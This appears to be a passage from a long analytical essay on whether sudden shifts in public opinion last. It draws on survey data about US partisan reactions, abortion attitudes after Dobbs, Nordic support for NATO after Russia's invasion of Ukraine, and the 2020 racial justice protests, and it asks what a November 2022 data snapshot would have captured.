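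The thermometer cannot show which issues have divided the public in this way. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review of research, distinguishes polarization over issues, where opinions cluster around two opposed positions, from dislike of the other group. Two people can agree about taxes and still distrust each other because they vote differently. Anyone making a snapshot would therefore have to look at the spread of answers to each question. On some questions, such as trust in scientists and abortion, the average hides a wide gap between the parties.

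### Answers that depend on who is president

Party loyalty also affects answers to questions that do not mention a party. Kennedy and Kikuchi report on three surveys that asked Americans about the country's position in science. Two were taken under Joe Biden and one under Donald Trump.

| | September 2022 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US is losing ground in science: Democrats | 36% | 37% | 65% |
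| US is losing ground in science: Republicans | 42% | 44% | 32% |
| Very important for the US to lead in science: Democrats | 60% | 56% | 63% |
| Very important for the US to lead in science: Republicans | 50% | 51% | 54% |

After the presidency changed hands, the share of Democrats who thought the country was losing ground in science rose by 28 points, while the share of Republicans who thought so fell by 12. The Trump administration had cut research grants and the federal science workforce, which gave Democrats a reason for concern, but Republicans judging the same country became more optimistic. Priorities stayed fairly steady even as these evaluations reversed, and the share in each party who thought it very important for the United States to lead in science changed by no more than 7 points.

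In the Wisconsin panel, even people's reports of their finances and happiness shifted when the presidency changed parties. In autumn 2024, under Biden, 35% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans agreed that things in the country were going to get worse. By spring 2025, under Trump, the figures were 84% and 26%. The share who said their family finances had improved fell from 32% to 11% among Democrats and rose from 10% to 20% among Republicans. Happiness fell from 59% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 52% to 58% among Republicans. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal cautions that a survey mostly about politics probably made people think of politics when they answered, and that some of these changes are partisan cheerleading.

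National averages can hide such reversals completely. In both autumn 2024 and spring 2025, 65% of the panel agreed that American democracy was getting weaker. Between the two surveys, the share rose from 61% to 84% among Democrats and fell from 76% to 51% among Republicans. On a question like this one, who was in office would heavily affect a snapshot that recorded each party separately to preserve the divisions between them, but would hardly affect a snapshot of the national average.

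Because a Democrat was president in November 2022, a record made then would show Republicans as gloomier about the country, and Democrats as more content, than they were three years later. It would also include Republicans' reaction to losing in 2020. Holliday and colleagues cite figures showing that Republicans' faith in election results fell from 77% in 2018 to 40% in 2020 and had recovered only to 44% by 2022. Just before the 2024 election, 13.8% of Republicans expected the result to reflect voters' preferences accurately. Just after Trump won, 63.2% thought it had, while the Democratic figure fell from 28% to 20%. Dartmouth's *Voters' Views of Their Own Party Shift After 2024 Election* (2024) calls the Republican figure effectively the mirror image of 2020. An AI system that treated the 2022 answers as Republicans' settled view of elections would have been out of date within two years.

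Views on how politicians ought to behave were much steadier. In the weekly surveys of 2022 and 2023, large majorities of both parties opposed ignoring court decisions, closing polling stations in the other party's areas and censoring hostile media. Support for political violence, from assault to murder, was between 1.7% and 3%. But support for breaking democratic rules rose slowly, by as much as 0.07 points a week on one item, or nearly 4 points over the year. The trends were weaker among people interviewed repeatedly, so some of that rise may come from changes in who took part.

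## Did the Dobbs decision change what Americans think about abortion?

On 2 May 2022 the news site Politico published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about a Mississippi law that banned abortion after 15 weeks of pregnancy. The draft showed that the Court intended to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. The Court did so on 24 June, leaving each state free to set its own law. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that by March 2026, 13 states with 23% of the population prohibited nearly all abortions, and another eight with 17% set limits of 20 weeks or less.

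It is hard to change anyone's mind about abortion. The panel surveys described earlier found hardly any lasting change in views on abortion in cases of rape, but that research did not rule out lasting change after major public events, and the end of *Roe* was such an event.

### Gallup's poll in the month of the leak

Each May, Gallup asks whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances, or under none. It then asks people who choose "certain" whether they mean most circumstances or only a few.

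| May of | Legal in all or most circumstances | Illegal in all circumstances | Morally acceptable | Calls self "pro-choice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43% | 18% | 43% | 48% |
| 2019 | 38% | 21% | 42% | 46% |
| 2020 | 43% | 20% | 44% | 48% |
| 2021 | 45% | 19% | 47% | 49% |
| 2022 | 53% | 13% | 52% | 55% |
| 2023 | 47% | 13% | 52% | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 2025 | 49% | 13% | 49% | 51% |
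| 2026 | 48% | 17% | 49% | 53% |

Support for legal abortion in all or most circumstances rose 8 points in 2022, to the highest level since Gallup began asking the follow-up question in 1994. Gallup interviewed people from 2 to 22 May, starting on the day of the leak, so nearly all the interviews must have come after the news. A snapshot compiled in November 2022 would have used this poll. If Gallup had interviewed people in April, the figure might have been several points lower, so the month of a snapshot matters as well as the year. Nobody can say how much lower, because Gallup's previous reading was a year old and opinion may have moved in the meantime for other reasons.

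In Gallup's own analysis, *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, Hogenboom-Jones concludes that the shift has become "the new normal". The shift's apparent size depends heavily on where the comparison starts.

| Change to May 2026 from | Legal in all or most circumstances | Morally acceptable | Calls self "pro-choice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | +10 | +7 | +7 |
| May 2021 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| May 2022 | −5 | −3 | −2 |

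Gallup's 2026 sample of 1,001 people has a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin for a change between two such polls is nearly 6 points. None of the changes since 2021 is that large. But all twelve readings from 2023 to 2026 on these three measures are above their 2021 level, which would be surprising if nothing had changed. The most likely explanation is a small, lasting rise, plus a temporary spike in May 2022. Support for broad legality had already grown by 7 points between 2019 and 2021, so part of the rise began before the leak.

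Changes in the share of Americans who call themselves "pro-choice" are especially hard to interpret. In May 2019, 46% chose the label when Gallup asked about it after the question on legality. In June, 52% chose it when Gallup asked about it on its own. Question order or chance could explain this 6-point rise, which happened without a ruling in between and was as large as the rise from 2021 to 2022.

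### Pew's return to the earlier level

Pew found less lasting change. In its March 2022 survey, 61% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases. The share was 63% in 2024 and 60% in January 2026. Hartig and colleagues describe this as a return to the level before the ruling.

Pew and Gallup word their questions differently, which matters for people in the middle. Pew's four answers all begin with "legal" or "illegal", so respondents have to pick a side. A woman who would allow abortion in early pregnancy, and later only for medical reasons, may well pick "legal in most cases" because "illegal in most" sounds like a ban. Gallup lets her first answer "legal only under certain circumstances", and she may then say that those circumstances are few. This probably accounts for much of the 12-point difference between Pew's 60% and Gallup's 48% in 2026.

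The samples differ too. Gallup telephones a new random sample each year, while Pew questioned 8,512 members of its standing panel, nearly all of them online, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Pew can therefore detect a 3-point fall that would be too small to distinguish from Gallup's sampling error. Gallup's method may also be more affected by changes in who agrees to talk. If the leak made angry supporters of abortion rights more willing to answer a pollster's call, Gallup would have recorded a rise even if nobody's view had changed. Weighting by age, education or party would not fully correct this.

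Different baselines explain the disagreement between Pew and Gallup about change better than wording or sampling does. Pew compares 2026 with March 2022, weeks before the draft opinion leaked. Gallup has no reading from that time and compares 2026 with 2021 and earlier. If support rose between May 2021 and March 2022, both could be right. Since 2024, support has fallen by 3 points in both series.

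Pew Research Center's *Broad Public Support for Legal Abortion Persists 2 Years After Dobbs* reported in 2024 that support for legal abortion had risen modestly in both parties since before the ruling. Support has declined since 2024, but only among Republicans and people who lean Republican, where it fell from 41% to 36%. Among Democrats it has been at least 84% since 2022. The gap between the parties is now 48 points, up from 24 in 2007. Nearly all of that widening came from Democrats, whose support rose from 63% to 84% while Republican support slipped from 39% to 36%.

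The Cooperative Election Study, a large survey that runs each autumn, also shows Republicans softening at first. In Religion Unplugged's *Did Dobbs Have A Noticeable Impact on Abortion Opinion?*, the political scientist Ryan Burge reports that 30% of Republicans favoured a total ban before the ruling, and 25% did in both 2022 and 2023. Among independents, support for a ban fell from 20% to 16%, then rose back to 19%. With data only to 2023, this looks like a lasting shift among Republicans and a temporary one among independents. Later Pew figures cast some doubt on the Republican shift. The share of Republicans who want medication abortion to be illegal in their state rose from 32% in 2024 to 43% in 2026, mostly because fewer were unsure.

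### The same people before and after

Yearly polls cannot show whether individuals changed their minds within weeks of the news. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (Clark, Paluck and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring this, partly because some of the researchers happened to have questioned 2,133 people online in April 2022 about cases before the Court. They questioned the same people again after the leak, starting on 13 May, and once more from 27 June, three days after the ruling. About three quarters of the original group completed all three waves. The team also surveyed a fresh sample of about 5,000 people in each of the two later waves. In total, the study used 5,489 panel interviews and 10,107 cross-sectional ones.

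The panel analysis compares each person's answers over time, so changes in who takes part affect it less. People who answer the same questions repeatedly may guess what the researchers are looking for, and the fresh samples guard against this.

| Question | Period | Change in the panel | Change in the fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view: abortion should be legal | Leak to ruling | No clear change | +2.6 points |
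| Other Americans think it should be legal | Leak to ruling | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Week at which a fetus becomes viable | Leak to ruling | −1.0 week | −0.7 week |
| *Roe* should be overturned | April to leak | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Legitimacy of the Court: Democrats | April to ruling | −11.3 | −11.4 |
| Legitimacy of the Court: Republicans | April to ruling | +7.8 | +7.1 |

People's own opinions moved least. Moral opposition to abortion did not change in either set of data, and the 2.6-point rise in support for legal abortion appeared only among new respondents, not among people interviewed twice. The university press offices reported this differently. Dartmouth's *Support Rises for Abortion Rights After High Court Ruling* (2023) quoted one of the researchers saying that support had increased. Stanford's *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played* (Gilson, 2023) said that the ruling had barely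 affected opinion, with around 60% supporting legal abortion before and after. Stanford's description is safer, because the rise may come from differences in who answered the survey.

People's beliefs about what other Americans think did change, shifting toward greater perceived support for abortion rights despite the ruling. Clark and colleagues suggest that people learned where the public stood from the reaction to the decision. They found 21 polls on abortion from the period, 20 of which showed strong support for abortion rights, and news coverage drew only on those 20. Immediately after the ruling, about 4 million tweets engaged with such polls. The survey cannot prove this explanation, since people who learned of the leak from social media were already more supportive of abortion rights.

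The Court seems to have persuaded some people on legal questions. Support for overturning *Roe* rose after the leak, mainly among Republicans, by 5.7 points in the panel and 12.2 in the fresh sample. The average respondent's estimate of when a fetus becomes viable, which the survey explained as "a human life", also moved from just above 15 weeks to just below, close to the limit in the Mississippi law. Gallup recorded its highest support for legal abortion in the same month, May 2022, so a snapshot's account of public opinion at that time would depend on whether its makers chose a question about abortion or one about *Roe*.

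Clark and colleagues asked about personal opinions and perceived norms only from the second wave onwards, not in April, so they could measure what the ruling added but not the effect of the earlier leak, which could explain Gallup's jump. A separate panel of about 3,000 people, which Clark had followed for two years, offers some evidence on the leak. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the panel members' personal opinions stayed the same after the leak, while their estimates of public support rose by about half as much as such estimates had changed after the Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. If the leak had changed the minds of 8 people in 100, this panel should have shown it, which counts against reading Gallup's jump as a mass change of opinion in three weeks.

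Opinion may have moved towards legal abortion later in the year. Bueno, Mena-Meléndez and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of the Dobbs v. Jackson decision on abortion attitudes*, put Pew's four-option question to 734 people in June 2022, before the ruling, and again between 17 October and 11 November. About two thirds gave the same answer both times, 19% moved towards legal abortion and 13% moved away from it. Some people always change their answers between surveys, but random changes should go about equally in both directions, and a split of 134 people to 89 is unlikely to be chance. The second wave ended 19 days before ChatGPT's release, so it shows opinion almost exactly as a snapshot would have captured it, but the first wave was conducted after the leak.

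Bueno and colleagues also asked people directly whether the ruling had changed their views. Among those who called themselves pro-choice, 34% said they had become more supportive of legal abortion, but only 16% gave a more permissive answer than in June. Someone who already wanted abortion to be legal in all cases could not give a more permissive answer, so by "more supportive" she may have meant that she now held the same opinion more strongly.

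### Did the damage to the Court last?

Views of the Court's legitimacy, which are evaluations, moved further than any attitude to abortion. Clark and colleagues found that unpopular rulings can damage the Court's standing, contrary to what political scientists had long held. They note that the Court also ruled on guns and religion in the days before their last survey. Those rulings cannot explain the earlier fall among Democrats after the leak, because the Court issued no major decision between the first two survey waves.

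Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, tested whether the damage to the Court persisted. He used three questions about support for the Court as an institution and counted the people who gave no supportive answers.

| Survey | No supportive answers |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022 | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

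Chance could explain the small improvement after July 2022 but not the difference from 2020. A snapshot from November 2022 would fall between the last two surveys and show public opinion of the Court at a low point.

Gibson also tested the theory that support for the Court recovers as anger over a ruling fades, because people who believe in the rule of law tend to support courts in general. By February 2023, people's approval or disapproval of *Dobbs* was much more weakly related to their support for the Court than it had been the previous July. Support for the rule of law and other democratic values was a much better predictor. This is what early recovery should look like, but nobody had measured those values straight after the ruling, so Gibson could not show that their link to support for the Court had weakened and then returned. Each survey also used different people, so he could not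 track changes in individuals, and six months was too short to settle the matter. Steven Greene, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, said in the university's *How the Dobbs Decision Continues to Shape U.S. Politics* (2026) that the Court's approval ratings were historically low and had not recovered as some observers expected.

### Is this the thermostat at work?

Greene, Laurel Elder and Mary-Kate Lizotte make the fullest case for a lasting change in their May 2026 book *Not Going Back*, which draws on about a dozen national surveys. In a Columbia Gorge News article, they argue that public opinion moved in the opposite direction as states brought in bans, and that these changes are not temporary. This resembles the thermostatic response described earlier, in which people want more of something once policy provides less of it.

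Their evidence has weaknesses as a test of permanence. Of the two surveys they designed themselves, the "before" survey took place in May 2022, the month of the leak, and the "after" survey in September 2023, too early to detect the fall that Pew found between 2024 and 2026. They also exaggerate how stable opinion was under *Roe*. They point out that between 1975 and 2021 the share of Gallup respondents favouring legal abortion in certain circumstances fell only from 54% to 48%, and the share favouring a complete ban only from 22% to 19%. But the share choosing Gallup's third answer, that abortion should be legal under any circumstances, rose from 21% to 32% over the same period.

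The thermostat explanation makes predictions that other surveys can check. Opinion should respond to policy, but Gallup's jump came before the ruling had changed any law. The explanation could still hold, since people may react to a change they see coming. The response should also be stronger in states that banned abortion, but Clark and colleagues found no such difference between states with bans set to take effect once *Roe* fell and other states. That is a weak test, because their last survey began three days after the ruling and their sample was too small for a full state-by-state analysis.

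People noticed the new laws. In states that now prohibit abortion, the share of people who said it would be difficult to get one locally rose from 51% in 2019 to 70% in 2023 and 73% in 2026, according to Hartig and colleagues. In states where it remains legal, the share rose only from 23% to 29%.

The thermostatic explanation has the most trouble with how long the change in opinion lasted. The bans are still in force, so the reaction to them should have lasted too. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of all Americans who thought an abortion would be difficult to get where they live rose from 39% to 45%, yet support for legal abortion fell by 3 points. Pew notes that support was higher in the years when the ruling had drawn attention to the issue. Fading attention fits the fall better than a thermostatic reaction does. Elder disagrees. She told Reid in an interview for *The American Prospect*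 that continuing attempts to restrict abortion would keep opinion at its more liberal level.

The wording of the standard question may be part of the problem. It asks whether abortion should be legal in most cases, which does not prompt respondents to compare their views with current law, so the model gives no strong reason to expect their answers to change. Pew asks whether it should be easier or harder to get an abortion where the respondent lives, which suits the model better. In January 2026, 32% said easier, 27% said harder and 38% said about the same as now.

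A longer series gives some support to the thermostatic explanation. Rainey and Jackson (2026), in *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, used the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2022 to separate the effects of age, survey year and generation. They counted how many of six situations each respondent thought should qualify for a legal abortion, from a danger to the woman's health to not wanting more children. Support differed little between generations but a good deal between survey years, with the largest pro-choice shift in 2022. They suggest that some earlier swings may have been thermostatic, but warn that an effect of survey year does not identify the event that caused it. The survey's change of method may also explain some of the high support in 2022.

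A gap between men's and women's views on abortion seems to have appeared since the ruling, though its size is uncertain. Their views had been similar for decades. Greene describes a gap of roughly 20 points in how many call themselves pro-choice, but in Gallup's 2026 poll 56% of women and 48% of men did. On whether abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances, Gallup found a larger gap, with 55% of women and 38% of men in favor, while Pew found a smaller one, 64% to 55%. Each Gallup poll includes only about 500 men and 500 women, so its gaps can change by several points by chance.

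### Who cares most

Even if nobody had changed sides, the ruling could have changed the politics of abortion by changing how much people cared. Imagine a public of 100 voters in which 60 support legal abortion and 40 oppose it. With invented figures for those who let the issue decide their vote:

| | Supporters who vote on it | Opponents who vote on it | Share supporting legal abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
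| Before the ruling | 6 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60% |
| After the ruling | 15 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 60% |

Among these committed voters, opponents at first outnumber supporters two to one, but afterwards supporters outnumber opponents nearly two to one. A survey of opinions alone would show no change.

For decades, Republicans and people who call themselves pro-life gave abortion a higher priority than their opponents did. But Elder, Greene and Lizotte found that in both 2022 and 2024, Democrats and people who call themselves pro-choice were more likely to name it as a top issue in deciding their vote. Roughly a third of Republicans held more permissive views than their party's position, and they became less likely to vote and more willing to support the other party. While *Roe* stood, these Republicans could vote for a candidate who opposed abortion without expecting a ban to follow.

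The way an issue matters to people can also change. Gibson found that in July 2022, people whose views on abortion rested on moral conviction judged the Court by those views. By February 2023 that link had almost disappeared, although people's views on abortion and the number who held them as moral convictions had hardly changed. He suggests that for some people abortion had turned from a mainly moral issue into a mainly political one.

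The makers of a snapshot could add a question about how important abortion is to people, but November 2022 would be an odd time to ask it. Greene told Reid that abortion would probably never again matter as much in an election as it did that autumn, and that by the 2026 campaign both parties seemed to be avoiding it in most prominent races.

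## What did the invasion of Ukraine and the 2020 racial justice protests change, and did it last?

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO, the Western military alliance, and neither country had majority support for joining. In November 2021, the Swedish defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, promised his party's congress that he would never take part in an application to join. His government applied six months later, with most Swedes in favour. In the United States, the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020 changed opinion within days, but part of that change was fading by September. Both cases test the assumption that when opinion shifts suddenly, most of the shift will fade.

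### Finland's new majority

Finnish support for joining NATO used to be steady at 20–30%, according to AFP's *Overwhelming support for NATO bid among Finns* (2022). Polls for the broadcaster Yle put it at 60% in March 2022 and 76% in early May. RFE/RL's *Finnish Support For NATO Membership Rises To 78 Percent, Poll Shows* reported that 78% viewed membership positively and 8% negatively in a survey the think tank EVA published on 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's release. A snapshot taken then would have recorded broad agreement on a policy that most Finns had not supported a year earlier.

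Finland joined NATO in April 2023. Wass, Aunesluoma and colleagues have since asked Finns five times how they would vote on membership today (*Purkupallon politiikka*, 2026).

| Date | For | Against | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 81% | 7% | 11% |
| November 2023 | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| April 2024 | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| March 2025 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| April 2026 | 73% | 13% | 13% |

Support was as high three years after the invasion as in May 2022, though the two polls worded the question differently. It fell by 10 points between April 2024 and April 2026. Wass and colleagues link the first and larger part of the fall to changes in American policy towards the alliance under Donald Trump, so the fall doesn't look like a reaction to Russia wearing off.

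The last part of the fall, between 2025 and 2026, may be partly due to who was surveyed. Support fell by 3 points in the whole sample, most of which was new, but by only 1 point among people who had answered all the earlier rounds. These returning respondents are older, better educated and more often male, and older people, better educated people and men all support membership more than other Finns do.

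### Thirty-five points in a year

The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has surveyed Swedes by post every autumn since 1986. In 2021, 29% called joining NATO a good proposal and 29% a bad one. A year later, 64% called it good and 14% bad. Bjereld and Oscarsson (2023), in *Jordskred i svensk Nato-opinion efter Rysslands invasion av Ukraina*, report that opinion on no other policy question in the institute's history has shifted so far between two yearly surveys.

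The institute had to change its question in 2022 because Sweden had already applied to join NATO. Until 2021 the survey asked about a proposal that Sweden should apply for membership, and in 2022 it asked about a proposal that Sweden should become a member. The new wording cannot explain most of the rise, since support also rose sharply in commercial polls that kept their wording. In Kantar Public's polls, it rose from 35% early in 2022 to 51% by 30 April.

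Swedish support for joining NATO rose unevenly. Kantar found 49% in favour in early March, shortly after the invasion. On 8 March the prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, said an application would destabilise Europe further, and by about 20 March support had dropped to 41%. Among supporters of her party, the Social Democrats, it fell further, from 38% to 27%. Those figures rest on only about 300 people per poll, but chance would not usually produce an 11-point fall. Support recovered in April, after Finland's prime minister said her country had to reconsider its position.

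This only partly fits Kiley and Vaisey's suggestion that people revise their views when political leaders visibly change theirs. Social Democratic supporters took a cue from their prime minister in March but then moved ahead of her. By 30 April, 51% of them wanted to join NATO, which their party did not endorse until 15 May. Support for joining also rose between 2021 and 2022 among followers of the two parties that stayed opposed, from 11% to 20% in the Left Party and from 9% to 34% among the Greens.

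### Why the Swedish shift lasted

In November 2022 there were good reasons to expect Swedish opinion to swing back. Support for joining NATO had risen before, from 29% in 2013 to 38% in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, but it was back to 29% by 2017. Bjereld and Oscarsson also report that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Swedish support for nuclear power at first fell by 15 to 20 points, but the institute's survey later that year showed a drop of only 6.

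The institute has not repeated its question on joining since 2022, because Sweden became a member in March 2024 and the question lost its meaning. Other questions have to stand in for it. Widmalm and Persson (2026), in *Ur askan i elden?*, report the share of Swedes with a positive view of NATO:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 62% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| Neither | 20% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
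| Negative | 14% | 15% | 15% | 14% |

Opposition to Swedish NATO membership hardly changed in 2023, and most of the 7-point dip in support came from people who switched to the neutral answer. In December 2025, Indikator Opinion asked 2,753 voters whether Sweden should leave NATO in the long run (*Den svenska Natoopinionen*, 2026). About 15% said yes and 62% said no, close to the shares who opposed and supported joining in 2022.

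Regret about joining NATO is harder to measure. In the 2025 SOM survey, about three in ten Swedes agreed wholly or partly that joining had been wrong (Berndtsson 2026, *Försvarsopinion i orostider*), about twice the share who wanted to leave. Some people may think Sweden should have stayed out but should not leave now, and some tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them.

The rise in Swedish support for NATO therefore looks like a lasting change, and it has outlasted some of the fear that came with it. The University of Gothenburg's *Swedish Trends 1986-2025* (2026) shows that the share of Swedes who found the situation in Russia very worrying jumped from 19% in the last survey before the invasion to 69% in the first one after it. That share then fell by a few points in each survey, to 56% in 2025, but support for NATO did not fall with it. Membership had become the existing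 policy, most large parties supported it, and leaving would have carried its own risk. Sweden had made no such commitment after Russia annexed Crimea, so support could slip back without anyone having to reverse a decision.

In 2025, 44% of the youngest group of Swedes viewed NATO positively, compared with 70% of the oldest. If today's young people stay less positive as they age, the shift could still fade as they replace older generations.

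### Defence, the European Union and refugees

In 2025, 57% of Swedes thought that reducing defence spending was a bad idea and 14% thought it was a good one, compared with 42% and 35% in 1986. In March 2026, a majority in Estonia, which borders Russia, wanted to spend at least 5% of national income on defence, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Majority of Estonian residents support defence budget of at least 5%*. The ministry commissioned the survey.

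Answers like these depend on current policy, as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence spending to 3.5% of national income by 2035, or 5% on a broad definition. Swedes who opposed defence cuts in 2022 and those who opposed them in 2025 were therefore defending budgets of different sizes. The answers also don't show what people would give up to fund defence. Wass and colleagues cite a comparison of several countries in which voters strongly opposed paying for defence by cutting social services. A record of only the defence answers would make the public look more willing to rearm than it is.

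The war also made the European Union more popular in Sweden, though less dramatically. Between 2014 and 2021, 50–60% of Swedes supported membership. *Mellan tvivel och entusiasm*, from the Swedish European policy research institute SIEPS, reports that support rose to 68% in 2022 and fell to 62% in 2023 and 2024. SIEPS's *Starkt stöd för EU* reports a recovery to 66% in 2025, a year in which relations with the United States became more strained. Without the 2025 figure, much of the rise could reasonably have seemed temporary. As with NATO in Finland, a later event affected opinion while it was still adjusting to the invasion, but in Sweden it pushed support in the same direction as the war had.

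*Finns want a strong and self-sufficient European Union* (2026), from the Finnish public fund Sitra, found in March 2026 that Finns have also come to expect the Union to protect its members and reduce harmful dependencies. Support for membership and demands for protection show what people think the Union is for, but not whether they feel more European.

The SOM series shows no sign that Swedes became more anxious about refugees in general after millions of Ukrainians fled into the European Union. The share who found the growing number of refugees very worrying fell from 40% at the start of the decade to 29% in 2025. Even so, 53% still thought accepting fewer refugees was a good proposal, and only 21% thought it was a bad one. Neither question mentions Ukrainians, so respondents may have sympathized with them without changing their views of other refugees.

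### New policies for an old priority

All these questions measure attitudes and evaluations, which can change even if people still rank security, tradition and freedom exactly as before. In Sweden's debate over NATO, for example, security remained the goal while beliefs about how to achieve it changed. Eight days before the invasion, the foreign minister told parliament that staying out of alliances served the country well and contributed to stability and security in northern Europe. In May, a parliamentary working group concluded that joining NATO would help prevent conflict in the region.

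That belief had been weakening for some time. *Opinioner 2025*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that in 2025, 20% of Swedes thought a military attack on their country was likely, up from 10% about seven years earlier and 1% about fifteen years earlier. Nearly half of the rise came before the invasion.

Swedes' views of their new obligations also suggest that they value NATO mainly as protection. When asked about NATO members in general, 89% say that Sweden should defend another member that is attacked. A separate question listed the members and had respondents tick those to which Sweden should not send soldiers. About 3% ticked Norway, Finland, Denmark or Iceland, but 40% ticked the United States, 48% Hungary and 64% Turkey. Widmalm and Persson read this as respondents trying to weigh the benefits of membership against its risks. A snapshot that kept only the general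 question would record a commitment that many respondents would not honour for some members.

The war may have made people rank security higher. Testing that would require giving the same values questionnaire before and after the invasion, ideally to the same people, and the NATO series cannot replace it. The size of the shift in that series is not evidence either way, because a person who has always put security first could change her mind about an alliance after one piece of news.

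Some attitudes were still changing long after November 2022. University of Helsinki's *Finns' security perceptions have adapted to the turmoil of world politics* reports that the share of Finns who would accept nuclear weapons on Finnish soil rose from 14% in summer 2023 to 28% in 2025, then fell to 22% by 2026. Support for letting nuclear weapons pass through the country rose from 27% to 46% between 2023 and 2025 and then held steady. A snapshot from November 2022 would have missed this second shift, which began only after Finland had joined NATO and Finns had to consider what membership might involve.

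### Far from the front

NATO surveys people in its member countries before its summits. The average share who would vote for membership rose clearly after the invasion and then stayed about level, at 72% in spring 2022 and 70% in spring 2024, though support varied widely between countries.

| Would vote for membership, spring 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Poland | 91% |
| Lithuania | 88% |
| Norway | 87% |
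| Portugal | 87% |
| Greece | 70% |
| Turkey | 69% |
| United States | 62% |
| France | 61% |
| Bulgaria | 59% |
| Slovenia | 58% |

Wass and colleagues link the pattern to perceived threat, which earlier research has found to increase support for defence cooperation. Nearness to Russia explains the pattern well enough in Poland and Lithuania, but not in Portugal, at the other end of Europe, or in Bulgaria, which is across the Black Sea from Russia. National history and party politics must matter too. In March 2026, 59% of Americans said their country benefits from NATO, including 82% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans.

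Russians and Finns seem to have reacted differently to the break between their countries. Public debate in each country has become openly critical of or hostile to the other. But a survey that Finland's foreign ministry commissioned from the Russian pollster Levada found that Russians' view of Finns had not worsened radically.

Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America were far from the war and did not face the choice that Finland and Sweden did. Their governments often saw the war differently too. Wass and colleagues say that the BRICS+ states, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa as well as Russia, sided with Russia. They add that China and most other states object to Western leadership of a rules-based international order rather than to the idea of such an order. Government positions are a poor guide to public opinion, so they do not show what Brazilians or Indians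 thought, but they are a reason not to assume that people there reacted as Swedes did.

How much of the Nordic shift a global snapshot would show depends on how it combines countries. Finland and Sweden together have about 16 million people, 0.2% of the world's population. If opinion in both moved by 35 points on some question and stayed the same everywhere else, a population-weighted average would change by 0.07 points. If each of the 66 countries and regions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey counted equally, the average would change by about 1 point. Neither average would show that two countries had reversed decades-old security policies. Only separate national records would show that, along with the fact that the invasion had a large effect in some countries and almost none in others.

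Survey dates would also make the snapshot uneven. The World Values Survey interviewed Ukrainians in 2020, before the invasion, so a snapshot built from its latest wave would miss the invasion's effect on their values.

### The summer of 2020

The protests after George Floyd's murder were the largest in the history of Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black Americans. In *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, Reny and Newman (2021) tracked opinion day by day through the protests using Nationscape, a large survey that was already running. Nationscape interviewed about 6,250 Americans a week, and the study used 378,507 interviews from July 2019 to September 2020.

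They compared people interviewed just before the protests spread with people interviewed just after. Let $t$ be the number of days from 28 May, the first day after protests had spread across the country, and let $y$ be the answer to a survey question. The effect is the jump in the average answer at that point:

$$\tau = \lim_{t \downarrow 0} E(y \mid t) - \lim_{t \uparrow 0} E(y \mid t)$$

They fitted one straight line to the days before and another to the days after, giving the most weight to the days closest to the event. If the first line ends at 1.90 and the second starts at 2.18, the estimated effect is 0.28. A slow trend already under way would appear in the slope of the lines, not in the gap between them.

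A comparison like this can mislead if an event changes who answers surveys, a problem that may also affect Gallup's abortion poll from the month of the leaked ruling. Reny and Newman found no rise in responses after the murder, and the people interviewed before and after it were demographically similar. The method cannot separate the effect of the protests from that of the murder itself, because the video and the first demonstrations appeared within a day of each other.

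Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale (27% of a standard deviation), equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving one step towards the unfavourable end. Belief that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale (16% of a standard deviation).

Views of the police worsened mostly among people already inclined to be critical of them, namely strong Democrats and people who scored low on measures of racial prejudice. Conservatives and people who scored high on those measures either did not shift or shifted slightly and then returned to their earlier views. The protests widened an existing division, which the national average would show only as a moderate shift.

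Protests rarely change opinion even this much. Gethin and Pons, in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, compared opinion before and after several recent American protest movements, and between places with more and less protest. All of the movements generated a lot of online activity, but only the protests after Floyd's death changed opinion. They shifted views on racial discrimination and increased votes for the Democrats. For the other movements, the estimated effects were close to zero and precise enough to rule out large ones.

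### June 2020 and November 2022

White Americans' views of the police and perceptions of discrimination quickly began moving back towards their earlier levels over the summer. The changes among Black, Latino and Asian Americans looked more durable, but the data cover only four months, ending in September 2020.

It is less clear whether the changes lasted. In Pew's surveys, confidence in police officers was still lower in 2025 than in April 2020, but so was confidence in the military and in religious leaders, whom the protests had not targeted, so the protests may not explain the decline. The bias tests described earlier instead suggest a reversal after 2021.

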